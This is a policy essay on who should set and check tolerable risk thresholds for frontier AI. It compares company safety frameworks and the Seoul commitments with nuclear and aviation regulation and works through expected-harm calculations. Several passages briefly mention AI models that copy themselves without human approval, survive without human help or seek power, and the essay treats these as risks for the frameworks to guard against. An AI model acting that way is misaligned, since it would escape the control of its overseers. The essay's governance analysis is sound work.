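# Who should decide how much AI risk is intolerable: companies, home governments and trusted third parties

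## The question and the terms it uses

Each time a company trains or releases a highly capable AI model, it exposes the public to some danger and decides that the danger is small enough. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen such companies promised to define in advance the point at which the risks become intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" that include their home governments. The promise left open whether the companies, a government, some outside body or the public should decide where that point lies.

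The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Their commitments concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text of the commitments in the policy archive AGORA, defines a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

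The harms at issue are large. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, mention cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems. They trace much of the danger to a few company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a finished model. Whoever makes such a decision accepts some level of risk for other people, even if no one has written that level down.

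### Risk and the limits on it

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A company that releases a model might, to take an example from Koessler and colleagues, be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon with the model's instructions. For harms of this sort, in which a person misuses a model, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected harm from each route of attack as a product of three numbers:

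*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

A model can increase the number of people who try to cause harm, the share of them who succeed, or the damage each success does. Anterola and colleagues multiply these three quantities with the model and again without it, then add up the differences across all routes to harm. The total measures marginal risk, the risk that a model adds compared with a chosen baseline.

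Risk tolerance is the most risk that an organisation or a society is willing to accept, and definitions differ on whose willingness counts. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, treats tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its own objectives. It does not prescribe a level, and advises organisations to define a reasonable one where no established guidelines exist. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. A company could therefore stay well within its own tolerance while creating far more risk than society is willing to accept.

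A risk threshold expresses a tolerance for risk as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, above which the risk is not accepted. Campos and colleagues give the example of a 10% limit on the chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Anyone can read this limit and say whether 10% is too much, but it is much harder to find out whether a given model stays below it.

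Companies have mostly preferred a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This threshold depends on what the model can do, not on the probability of an attack or the number of deaths. Testers can measure capability more reliably than they can estimate risk. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as an imperfect stand-in for risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to cause harm, what resources they have and how well society has prepared.

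The wording of a company's threshold can obscure whether it is a risk threshold or a capability threshold. OpenAI's first safety policy used the term "risk thresholds" for levels that Koessler and colleagues classify as capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues compared cyber thresholds and found that Google DeepMind's threshold takes effect when a model helps attackers enough to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level takes effect when a model can, for instance, automate a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

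A model may cross either kind of threshold and still go on sale if its developer adds enough safeguards. A red line rules out a capability or behaviour whatever the safeguards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 post on the OECD's AI website, gives the example of a system that copies itself without human approval. The post describes such a ban as fairly easy to define, since copying involves identifiable actions. It describes a ban on "power-seeking" as harder to define, because a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power might or might not count. People also use "red line" loosely. Beth Barnes of METR, a group that tests AI models, welcomed the Seoul thresholds as "red lines", although the companies had promised to stop only where safeguards could not bring the risk down.

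A safety framework, such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

A framework that doesn't state a risk tolerance still implies one. Campos and colleagues explain that any two of the following determine the third: the capability that triggers safeguards, the strength of those safeguards, and the risk that remains once they are in place. A company that has chosen its trigger and its safeguards has therefore also chosen how much risk to leave with the public, even if nobody there has calculated the figure. This choice can be very hard for an outsider to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*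 (2025) reports that one developer's warning sign was a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and that the graders could find no analysis linking that score to a harm.

### Setting the level, estimating the risk, checking compliance

"Who should decide?" covers three tasks, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones.

Setting the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement. Someone must weigh possible deaths against possible medical advances, decide how much money and delay a further reduction in risk is worth, and decide how cautious to be when the figures are poor. Koessler and colleagues add that the judgement also involves the value of a human life and the claims of future generations. Testing a model cannot answer these questions, and even complete knowledge of how it works gives a person no special authority on them.

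Estimating the risk is a factual judgement, though an uncertain one. There are few past incidents to learn from, so analysts rely on models of how an attack might unfold and on expert opinion. Neither companies nor governments can produce a good estimate alone because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on hostile groups and on the weak points of their own societies.

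Verifying compliance means checking that a company has stayed within the risk level, whoever set it. The checker might examine a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Checking requires skill, access and, above all, independence, since a company that wants to release a model has a motive to produce a low risk estimate. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to make their own estimates. Outsiders can already do some checks. For example, Anterola and colleagues propose a standard test in which a model tries to take over a simulated company network. Other checks require inside information, such as how often the company's identity checks let the wrong customer through. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cautions that rules meant to increase the number of audits may also encourage auditors to do poor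 ones.

A body fit for one of these tasks may be unfit for another. An elected legislature can speak for the public on how much danger is tolerable, but few of its members could judge whether a model can design a virus. The developer's own staff may understand the model better than anyone, but their employer earns money if the risk is judged tolerable. A specialist auditor can check whether a company followed its rules without any standing to say what the rules should allow.

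Under international risk management standards, an organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then analyses the risk, and only then compares the two (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). The order matters because someone who already has the risk estimate can choose a limit to fit it.

Fact and value are not perfectly separate, however, because analysts need to know which harms count, over what period and in which places, before they can estimate anything. A limit that covers twelve months may miss a weapon that takes years to build. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the US government and the European Commission among the sources for its risk categories. Consulting them on which risks to track is different from asking them how much of each risk to accept.

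People also have to make value judgments when the facts are uncertain. OpenAI once announced that, after tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the level above "High" in its cyber thresholds. The evidence left the capability possible but unproven, so somebody had to decide whether that possibility was enough to act on. More testing can reduce the uncertainty, but it cannot settle how cautious to be about what remains.

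### One estimate under two limits

In an invented example, the chance of an attack killing 10,000 people is 0.10% a year, and a new model would raise it to 0.15%. The increase is 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005. Multiplying that by 10,000 deaths gives 5 extra expected deaths a year. This is an average, because the attack would kill 10,000 people in a very rare year and would not happen in the others.

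The model passes under a regulator that allows it to add up to 10 expected deaths a year. It fails under a second regulator that allows it to add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack on this scale, because it adds 0.05 points.

The two regulators accept the same estimate, so further research on the model would not resolve their disagreement, which is over what to limit and how strictly. The first counts deaths and would treat five separate fatal accidents a year as equal to this small chance of a massacre. The second limits the chance of a massacre specifically, perhaps because a society may not recover from losing 10,000 people at once as it does from scattered losses. The second limit is also stricter here, since a 0.01 percentage point risk of an attack this size amounts to one expected death a year. Both positions are reasonable, and choosing between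 them is a matter of values.

Suppose the analysts overestimated the model's effect by a factor of ten. The true increase is then 0.005 percentage points, or half an expected death a year, and the model is within both limits. If they had underestimated the effect by the same factor, the model would exceed both.

| Added yearly probability of the attack | Extra expected deaths a year | Limit of 10 expected deaths | Limit of 0.01 percentage points |
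|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points (the original estimate) | 5 | passes | fails |
| 0.005 points (the estimate was ten times too high) | 0.5 | passes | passes |
| 0.5 points (the estimate was ten times too low) | 50 | fails | fails |

So a dispute about either values or facts can change the verdict on its own. A factor of ten is a plausible assumption. For their cyber calculations, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That tenfold range doesn't yet include uncertainty about how much AI adds. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit.

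The choice of baseline can affect whether a model passes as much as either dispute. Suppose, still within the invented example, that a rival's model has already raised the yearly chance of the attack to 0.145%. Compared with the world as it now is, the new model adds only 0.005 percentage points and passes both limits. Ten releases in a row could each add 0.005 points and pass, yet together add the 0.05 points that the second regulator refused to accept from one model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk climbs while each step looks small. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also include in the baseline the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

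### The candidates

Five groups could take on one or more of the three tasks.

- Companies build the models, run many of the tests and, where no law intervenes, make the final decision on release.
- Home governments have legal authority over the companies based in their countries, and can draw on secret intelligence about who might misuse a model.
- Other governments answer for people whom a foreign company's model could harm, and at Seoul, the UK government reported, countries agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds.
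- Trusted third parties are bodies outside the company, such as evaluators, auditors, institutes and standards bodies, that advise on thresholds or check them; Anthropic would have third parties determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate.
- The public bears the risk, and could take part through elections, consultations or panels of citizens; Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes.

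## How nuclear power, aviation and other industries set acceptable risk before AI

In most dangerous industries, a government agency sets the acceptable level of risk, and companies must show that they stay within it. The agencies express these levels as numbers, but people have argued since the 1960s over whether anyone can measure how much risk a society is willing to accept.

### Reading risk tolerance from past behaviour

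In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr thought that accident statistics could show how much risk is acceptable. People had used cars, aircraft and electricity for decades, and he reasoned that society had by trial and error reached a reasonable balance between each technology's benefits and the deaths it caused. Death rates would then show what people tolerate, and a regulator could apply the same pattern to a new technology without asking anyone.

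Starr estimated the benefits and the risk of death for a range of activities and suggested three patterns. People seemed willing to accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they chose than from those imposed on them. Acceptable risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit. People also seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

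In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed Starr's data and got different numbers. Starr had based his cube rule partly on miners, whose pay rose with the danger of their work. Otway and Cohen subtracted the roughly $2 an hour that miners earned for their labour alone, and found that the remaining danger money rose in simple proportion to the risk. Among voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit, so Starr had placed it arbitrarily. Without it, risk rose with roughly the sixth power of the benefit. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the acceptable risk by 2, 3.5 or about 64, depending on which data a regulator used. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so there was no steady 1,000-fold gap between them.

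A single data point could change greatly with the method used to estimate it. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used utilities' revenue instead and got about $100. Starr had attached caveats to his analysis, and Otway and Cohen objected mainly to readers who treated its results as laws of behaviour.

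People may put up with a risk without approving of it, a deeper problem that better data would not have solved. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The members generally judged the existing risks unacceptably high. They cannot represent a whole country, but their answers cast doubt on a method that takes existing risk as evidence of consent.

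### Why no method gives a value-free answer

The US nuclear regulator commissioned a wider study, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), in which Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues sorted the methods for deciding which risks are acceptable into three groups. These were experts' professional judgement, the search for precedents (which includes Starr's method) and formal analysis, which calculates the best decision from a model. The researchers rated the methods on seven objectives, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and found that none could reliably identify the most acceptable option.

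Fischhoff and colleagues observed that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits. A reactor that exposes its neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death might be a good choice if the alternative is a coal plant twice as dangerous, but it would be a poor one if a cheap extra pump could halve the risk. No single number can therefore express "acceptable risk" for a whole society. Somebody also has to decide which options and harms to compare, and this often settles the outcome before any calculation begins. Fischhoff and colleagues called the choice of method "a political decision with a distinct message about who should rule", because each method favours some interests over others.

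Surveys have problems too, because people may have no settled view on a new and complicated hazard, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Experts also miss things, which people outside the field can sometimes point out. Fischhoff and colleagues recommended using several methods together and involving the public and its representatives in the decision.

A government can still adopt a number for acceptable risk, but whoever sets it needs the authority to make a value judgement for other people. Regulators have dealt with this in different ways.

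### The UK nuclear bands

The UK's figures for tolerable risk grew out of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. Until then, people had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992.

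The Executive distinguished tolerable risks from acceptable ones. To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. To accept a risk is to take it more or less as it is. The distinction produces three bands:

- Above a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public, the risk is unacceptable and the regulator refuses it.
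- Below 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and needs no further precautions.
- Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost far more than the added safety is worth.

When the revised version appeared, The Independent's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'* reported a stricter ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations.

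Papers on AI sometimes give these limits in a misleading unit. Koessler et al. and Ziosi et al. quote them "per plant-year", as though they were limits on deaths per plant, but the Executive expresses fatal risk as one person's chance of dying in a year. If 10,000 people lived near a station and each faced a 1 in 10,000 annual risk, one of them would die each year on average. A limit of one death per 10,000 plant-years would be 10,000 times stricter.

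The Executive used a looser form of Starr's approach, comparing risks with familiar ones to give a sense of scale. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about that of dying in a traffic accident, and 1 in a million is about that of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. The Executive cautioned that two hazards with the same death rate can mean different things to people. For instance, people seemed more willing to tolerate sudden death from household electricity, which killed 40 people a year, than a more insidious hazard such as poisoning.

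Many decisions about acceptable risk fall in the middle band. Suppose an existing station exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 50,000 risk of death a year, or 0.02 expected deaths a year in total. A new filter that halves the risk would prevent 0.4 expected deaths over 40 years. Whether the operator must buy it depends on its price and on how much the regulator thinks a life is worth, so the operator and the regulator still have to make value judgements after the bands are set.

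Different people set the risk levels, estimated the risk and judged the safety case. The Health and Safety Executive, a body of three people with about 4,500 staff, set the levels. It answered to a Health and Safety Commission with members from employers, employees, local authorities and the public, but the law barred the Commission from telling it how to decide a particular licence. Companies estimated the risk. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the case for a new reactor design, compares the developer's own probability estimates with the regulator's targets. The Executive's nuclear inspectors then judged whether the operator's safety case was adequate, using principles they had first published in 1979.

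The Executive wrote that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, with experts advising them, but few of those people took part in the consultation. The draft came out in February 1988, and Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, gives 6 May as the deadline for comments. Only 24 organisations and individuals had responded by late July, according to a later entry in Hansard (1988). The Commission agreed with its advisory committee on nuclear safety and endorsed the proposed risk levels for existing and planned reactors, provided that strict regulation continued. A second public inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely and largely accepted it. The risk levels are legitimate more because of the two inquiries and the ministers who answered to Parliament than because of the consultation.

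### The US nuclear safety goals

American regulators set limits on the risk of accidents as well as deaths. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison of safety rules by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives two figures used by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chance of damage to a reactor's core should stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and the chance of a large release of radioactive material below 1 in a million. A country with 100 reactors exactly at these limits could expect core damage once a century and a large release once in 10,000 years.

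The American figure of 1 in 10,000 is for core damage, which need not kill anyone if the containment holds, so it measures a different risk from the British figure. France sets its core damage limit ten times lower than the American one, at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

Behrens and Özcan describe the Commission's standard for people living near a plant as a requirement that nuclear power pose no more risk than other ways of producing energy. Judging nuclear power against the alternatives fits the point that Fischhoff and colleagues had made to the Commission. Someone still has to make the value judgement that the risk from other energy sources is acceptable.

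The Commission chose the goals, and Koessler and colleagues cite its 1983 document as an example of setting thresholds with public consultation. Accounts differ on how directly the numerical goals bind operators. Behrens and Özcan write that operators must demonstrate that they meet them, while Koessler and colleagues write that the regulator consults the risk thresholds when deciding what safety measures to require. The Commission adopted its goals as a statement of policy, which fits the second account better. It also licenses and inspects the plants, and operators must update their safety analyses as new information comes in.

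### One in a billion per flight-hour

The US aviation figure is the strictest of the three. Koessler and colleagues quote it from a 1988 document of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator: "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This limit covers failures of the aircraft, such as a control system that stops working, but not crashes from other causes, such as a pilot flying a working aircraft into a mountain.

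Aviation's limit of one in a billion is 1,000 times smaller than one in a million, but it applies to each hour of flight rather than each year of life or of reactor operation, and a large fleet accumulates hours quickly. For example, 10,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would fly 30 million hours in total. At the limit, a given failure of this kind would occur somewhere in that fleet about once in 33 years.

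The FAA sets this figure, following international standards, and Koessler and colleagues mention no public consultation on it. Manufacturers supply analyses showing that their designs comply, and the FAA then certifies the aircraft and carries out regular audits.

This arrangement failed when two Boeing aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. Behrens and Özcan recount that Boeing had not shared with regulators or pilots critical information about an automated control feature, which acted on faulty sensor data and forced the aircraft into dives. The United States had a strict limit and an experienced agency to enforce it, but the agency depended on Boeing for facts that Boeing withheld. In response, the government tightened its certification and oversight of manufacturers.

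| | UK nuclear | US nuclear | US aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number limits | One person's chance of death in a year | Accidents per reactor-year | Aircraft failures per flight-hour |
| Limit | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Core damage: 1 in 10,000; large release: 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Who sets it | Health and Safety Executive | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FAA |
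| Who estimates the risk | Operator or developer | Operator | Manufacturer |
| Who checks | Nuclear inspectorate | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | FAA |

### What the industries have in common

Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear energy and aviation with food and medicines. They found that in all four, government agencies define the acceptable level of risk and companies must prove they meet it. Companies of the same type in the same country follow the same rules, and oversight continues after a product goes on sale or a plant starts up.

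The form of the limit varies much more. Food regulators cap pesticide residues and the daily intake of chemicals. Medicines regulators weigh benefits to patients against side effects, case by case, and may revise their decisions as patients' reports come in. Australia's aviation authority relies more on individual safety cases than its American and European counterparts do. Ziosi and colleagues describe a European transport rule that a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing ones.

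In late 2024, Behrens and Özcan found that frontier AI companies defined acceptable risk for themselves and that governments tested models only where the companies agreed to it. They called this an "inversion" of normal practice in other industries, and some proposals would bring AI into line with that practice. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with industries that already had well-developed safety systems, so their comparison shows how such industries divide the work, but not how much of their safety comes from governments setting the acceptable level of risk. Their separate example of banking before the 2008 crisis gives some support to the case for government limits. American regulators trusted banks to manage their own risks, and the banks took on more and more of them.

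Behrens and Özcan note that older industries often set risk thresholds surprisingly late, after an accident had harmed the public. Modern medicines regulation followed the thalidomide scandal of the 1950s and 60s, and the United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed.

### A limit for one person applied to 8 billion

The British lower limit sounds very cautious, at 1 in a million a year. A frontier model could in principle expose everyone on Earth, and the same limit would then allow a large number of deaths:

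*1/1,000,000 per person per year × 8,000,000,000 people = 8,000 expected deaths per year*

A nuclear station that exposed 10,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million risk of death each year would cause one expected death a century. An AI model that exposed all 8 billion people to the same risk would cause 8,000 expected deaths a year. To hold AI to the nuclear station's total, a regulator would have to limit individual risk to about 1 in 800 billion a year, and nobody could check compliance with that limit. If the limit of 1 in a million applied to each model separately, ten models could together cause 80,000 expected deaths a year.

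The individual limit still makes sense despite this calculation, because it stops a regulator from imposing a large risk on a few people for the benefit of everyone else. Each person has the same claim to that protection, whatever the size of the population. The benefits of AI could also reach billions of people. For comparison, British society was living with more than 5,000 road deaths a year when the Executive published its bands.

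However, a limit on individual risk does not distinguish between people dying separately and everyone dying at once. In a world of 8 billion people, each person faces a 1 in a million annual risk if 8,000 people die separately every year, and also if there is a 1 in a million chance each year that everyone dies. The Health and Safety Executive treated risk to society separately from risk to individuals, and a limit for AI would need to do the same.

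### Missing records, uncertain benefits and borders

By combining the failure rates of individual parts, nuclear engineers could estimate a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk without 10,000 years of reactor records. Ziosi and colleagues describe how analysts trace an accident back to its causes and forward to its possible consequences. Suppose a cooling pump fails once in 100 years, and its backup fails one in every 100 times the plant needs it. If the two failures are independent, the reactor loses both pumps about once in 10,000 years. Analysts can learn both failure rates from the testing and use of many pumps.

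There is far less evidence for estimating risks from frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues point out that loss of human control over an AI system has no relevant historical record, and some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a probability. Misuse is also harder to estimate than pump failure, because an attacker will look for the weakest safeguard. Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues for now want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and to inform decisions, but not to dictate them. They describe the US nuclear regulator as using risk thresholds in a similarly indirect way.

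Estimates of nuclear risk also had gaps. The Independent reported that the Health and Safety Executive had set a ceiling on the risks from Britain's older nuclear stations but could not estimate those risks.

The benefits of AI are also harder to weigh. A medicines regulator can assess whether a drug helps patients with a particular disease, but a general-purpose model might help both medical researchers and criminals.

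Some risks also cross borders. The Executive observed that a dam endangers the people near it while people farther away share the benefits. Within one country, both groups can vote for the government that approves the dam. People abroad have no such vote when a US agency makes a decision about an American model, even if they could die as a result. Aviation partly addresses this through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency whose 193 member states work to common standards. Nuclear power also has international standards, but many are not legally binding, and national authorities choose their own risk thresholds.

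Defenders of the comparison can reply that nuclear power was also a young industry when officials first limited its dangers. British history partly supports this. According to the government's answer in Hansard (1987), inspectors had applied the same radiation limit since Britain began licensing power reactors in 1959: no one outside the site boundary should receive more than 5 millisieverts a year from a reactor's normal operation. Like a capability threshold, this rule limited something measurable, the radiation dose, and did not state what probability of a fatal accident was tolerable. A government can therefore impose limits on a new industry before anyone can estimate its risks well. But Britain did not publish tolerable levels of risk until nearly thirty years after that first dose limit.

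## Companies write their own thresholds and promise to seek outside input, 2023 to May 2024

Frontier AI companies began writing limits for their own models in 2023, before any law required it. Three had published safety frameworks by the time of the Seoul summit: Anthropic (2023) in September, OpenAI (2023) in December and Google DeepMind (2024) on 17 May, four days before the summit opened. All three have since replaced these first versions, which still matter as history because the Seoul commitments largely extended the same approach to other companies.

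### Three frameworks, approved in-house

Anthropic based the structure of its policy on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The policy covered only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have happened without the model. Anthropic placed its model of the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the comparison so that it could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's.

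To avoid passing a threshold unnoticed, Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind its abilities, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model still needed a sixfold increase in effective compute to reach the threshold. After a warning, Anthropic would pause training unless the security required for the next level was already in place. During the pause, staff could also conclude that the test had been too cautious, write a new one, update the policy and resume training.

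Anthropic's board approved the policy. Later changes also needed its approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, gave substantial advice, and Anthropic planned to work out the biological threats with outside biosecurity experts. Anthropic promised to consult governments only if it wanted to loosen its own restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building a more powerful AI.

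OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in each of four fields: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model counted as high risk for weapons if, for instance, it could help anyone who had taken an introductory biology course create a biological threat. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would not continue developing it if it scored critical. The company called its current levels "speculative".

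At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The company's leadership appointed the group's members and could decide without them. OpenAI promised that independent auditors would check its test results, at intervals set by the group or when the leadership or board asked. The auditors' job was to confirm that the results were accurate, not to judge whether "medium" risk was tolerable for release.

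Google DeepMind looked for the main routes by which a model could cause severe harm, and set each threshold at the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in causing it. One threshold was the ability to speed up AI research significantly, such as by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in the company's announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, that its Frontier Safety Team had coordinated the work and that the company's response to a warning should weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The framework did not name anyone who had to approve that judgement. The company left involving outside authorities and experts to future versions.

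### The UK government's menu

Five weeks after Anthropic's policy took effect, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It described seven practices that a policy for "responsible capability scaling" might include, such as assessing risks, setting thresholds in advance, tying safeguards to each threshold and preparing for a pause. Several companies published their safety policies the same day, at the Technology Secretary's request.

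The guidance recommended thresholds based on outcomes, such as a level of cyberattack or fraud that a release must not cause. Companies would translate these into specific tests, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold. The guidance also suggested acceptance criteria, which are standard in many other fields. For example, a company might accept a risk only after reducing it to a level as low as reasonably practicable.

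Officials also suggested that companies publish their thresholds and set them in consultation with affected groups and government authorities. They reasoned that thresholds often involve harms and benefits to the rest of society, and that some groups may suffer more than others. Companies would tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. A company's board might approve the policy, and named individuals might be accountable for the main decisions.

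None of this was compulsory. The government called its guidance a "potential menu" and wrote that the companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

### Anthropic's policy against limits on large accidents

Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues compared Anthropic's policy with this guidance in *Responsible Scaling* (2024), written for a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They chose Anthropic partly because an earlier independent review had ranked it first among AI companies on responsible scaling. They praised the company's commitment to pause but found its thresholds too vague to verify, because experts could easily disagree about what counts as a "substantial" increase in risk.

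They wanted companies to use numbers, and looked for them in other industries' limits on "societal risk", the risk of a single event that kills many people. A survey by Flamberg and colleagues (2016) had collected such limits from several countries. For events with at least 1,000 deaths, the highest tolerable frequency ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The UK's Health and Safety Executive had set the loosest limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The Czech Republic applied the strictest limit to hazardous facilities. The British figure limits how often a disaster may happen, and is separate from the Executive's ceiling on one person's yearly chance of death, which is also 1 in 10,000.

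Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted stricter limits for larger disasters. If the limit for a disaster that kills 1,000 people is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, a proportionally lower limit for one that kills 10,000 is 1 in 100,000. Both allow an average of 0.1 deaths a year.

Their judgement that Anthropic's policy probably exceeded the range rests on the company's early guess at level 4. A model might reach that level, Anthropic had written, when AI became "the primary source of national security risk in a major area", such as biological weapons. AI would then have to contribute at least as much risk as everything else combined. Research by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) had put the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths, without AI, above 1%. So AI would add at least another 1% before level 4 applied:

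*1 in 100 a year ÷ 1 in 10,000 a year = 100 times the loosest limit in the range*

The calculation supports the criticism that the strongest safeguards might have arrived very late. It doesn't show that Anthropic would have left the public with a 1% yearly risk of disaster. Industrial limits like the Czech one normally apply to the risk that remains with safeguards working, whereas level 4 was a trigger for stronger safeguards, and a model just below it would already have had those of level 3. The calculation also covers the risk from AI as a whole, while the Czech limit applies to hazardous facilities.

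A second criticism, which applies whatever the right number is, is that Anthropic defined level 4 relative to other dangers, so the trigger would move with them. If advances in biotechnology raised the risk without AI to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before level 4 applied. A less scrupulous company could also choose whichever estimate of the existing danger suited it. Anderson-Samways and colleagues recommended limits on the absolute amount of risk that AI adds.

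They tentatively suggested placing level 4 somewhere in the range and level 3 about 100 times lower. The strictest limit in the range is a million times lower than the loosest, so somebody would still have to make a large value judgement. They thought this should eventually fall to a government body, such as the UK's technology department or NIST, or to an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up. These options are very different, because an industry body would leave the decision with the companies collectively.

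Either body could at least apply one standard to every company. Anderson-Samways and colleagues feared that a strict threshold at one company would achieve little if its competitors raced ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now similarly argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of 21 May 2024 spread the idea of a safety framework to companies in six countries. Nine of the sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

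The United States was therefore the home government of most signatories. The UK co-hosted the summit but was the home government of none. Google DeepMind works from London, but only the location of a company's headquarters counts.

The text in AGORA has eight clauses. Under clause I, companies assess the risks of their models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should also consider test results from others, such as independent evaluators and their home governments.

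Clause II deals with the level of risk. Each company sets out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them, and monitors how close its models come. The clause adds four expectations:

- The company should define its thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate".
- The thresholds should align with relevant international agreements that its home government has joined.
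- The company should explain how it decided on the thresholds.
- It should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

Companies may define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use it, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them. A company could therefore keep using capability thresholds, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, without stating what probability of disaster it would accept. The worked examples would help outsiders by giving them concrete cases of intolerable risk to dispute.

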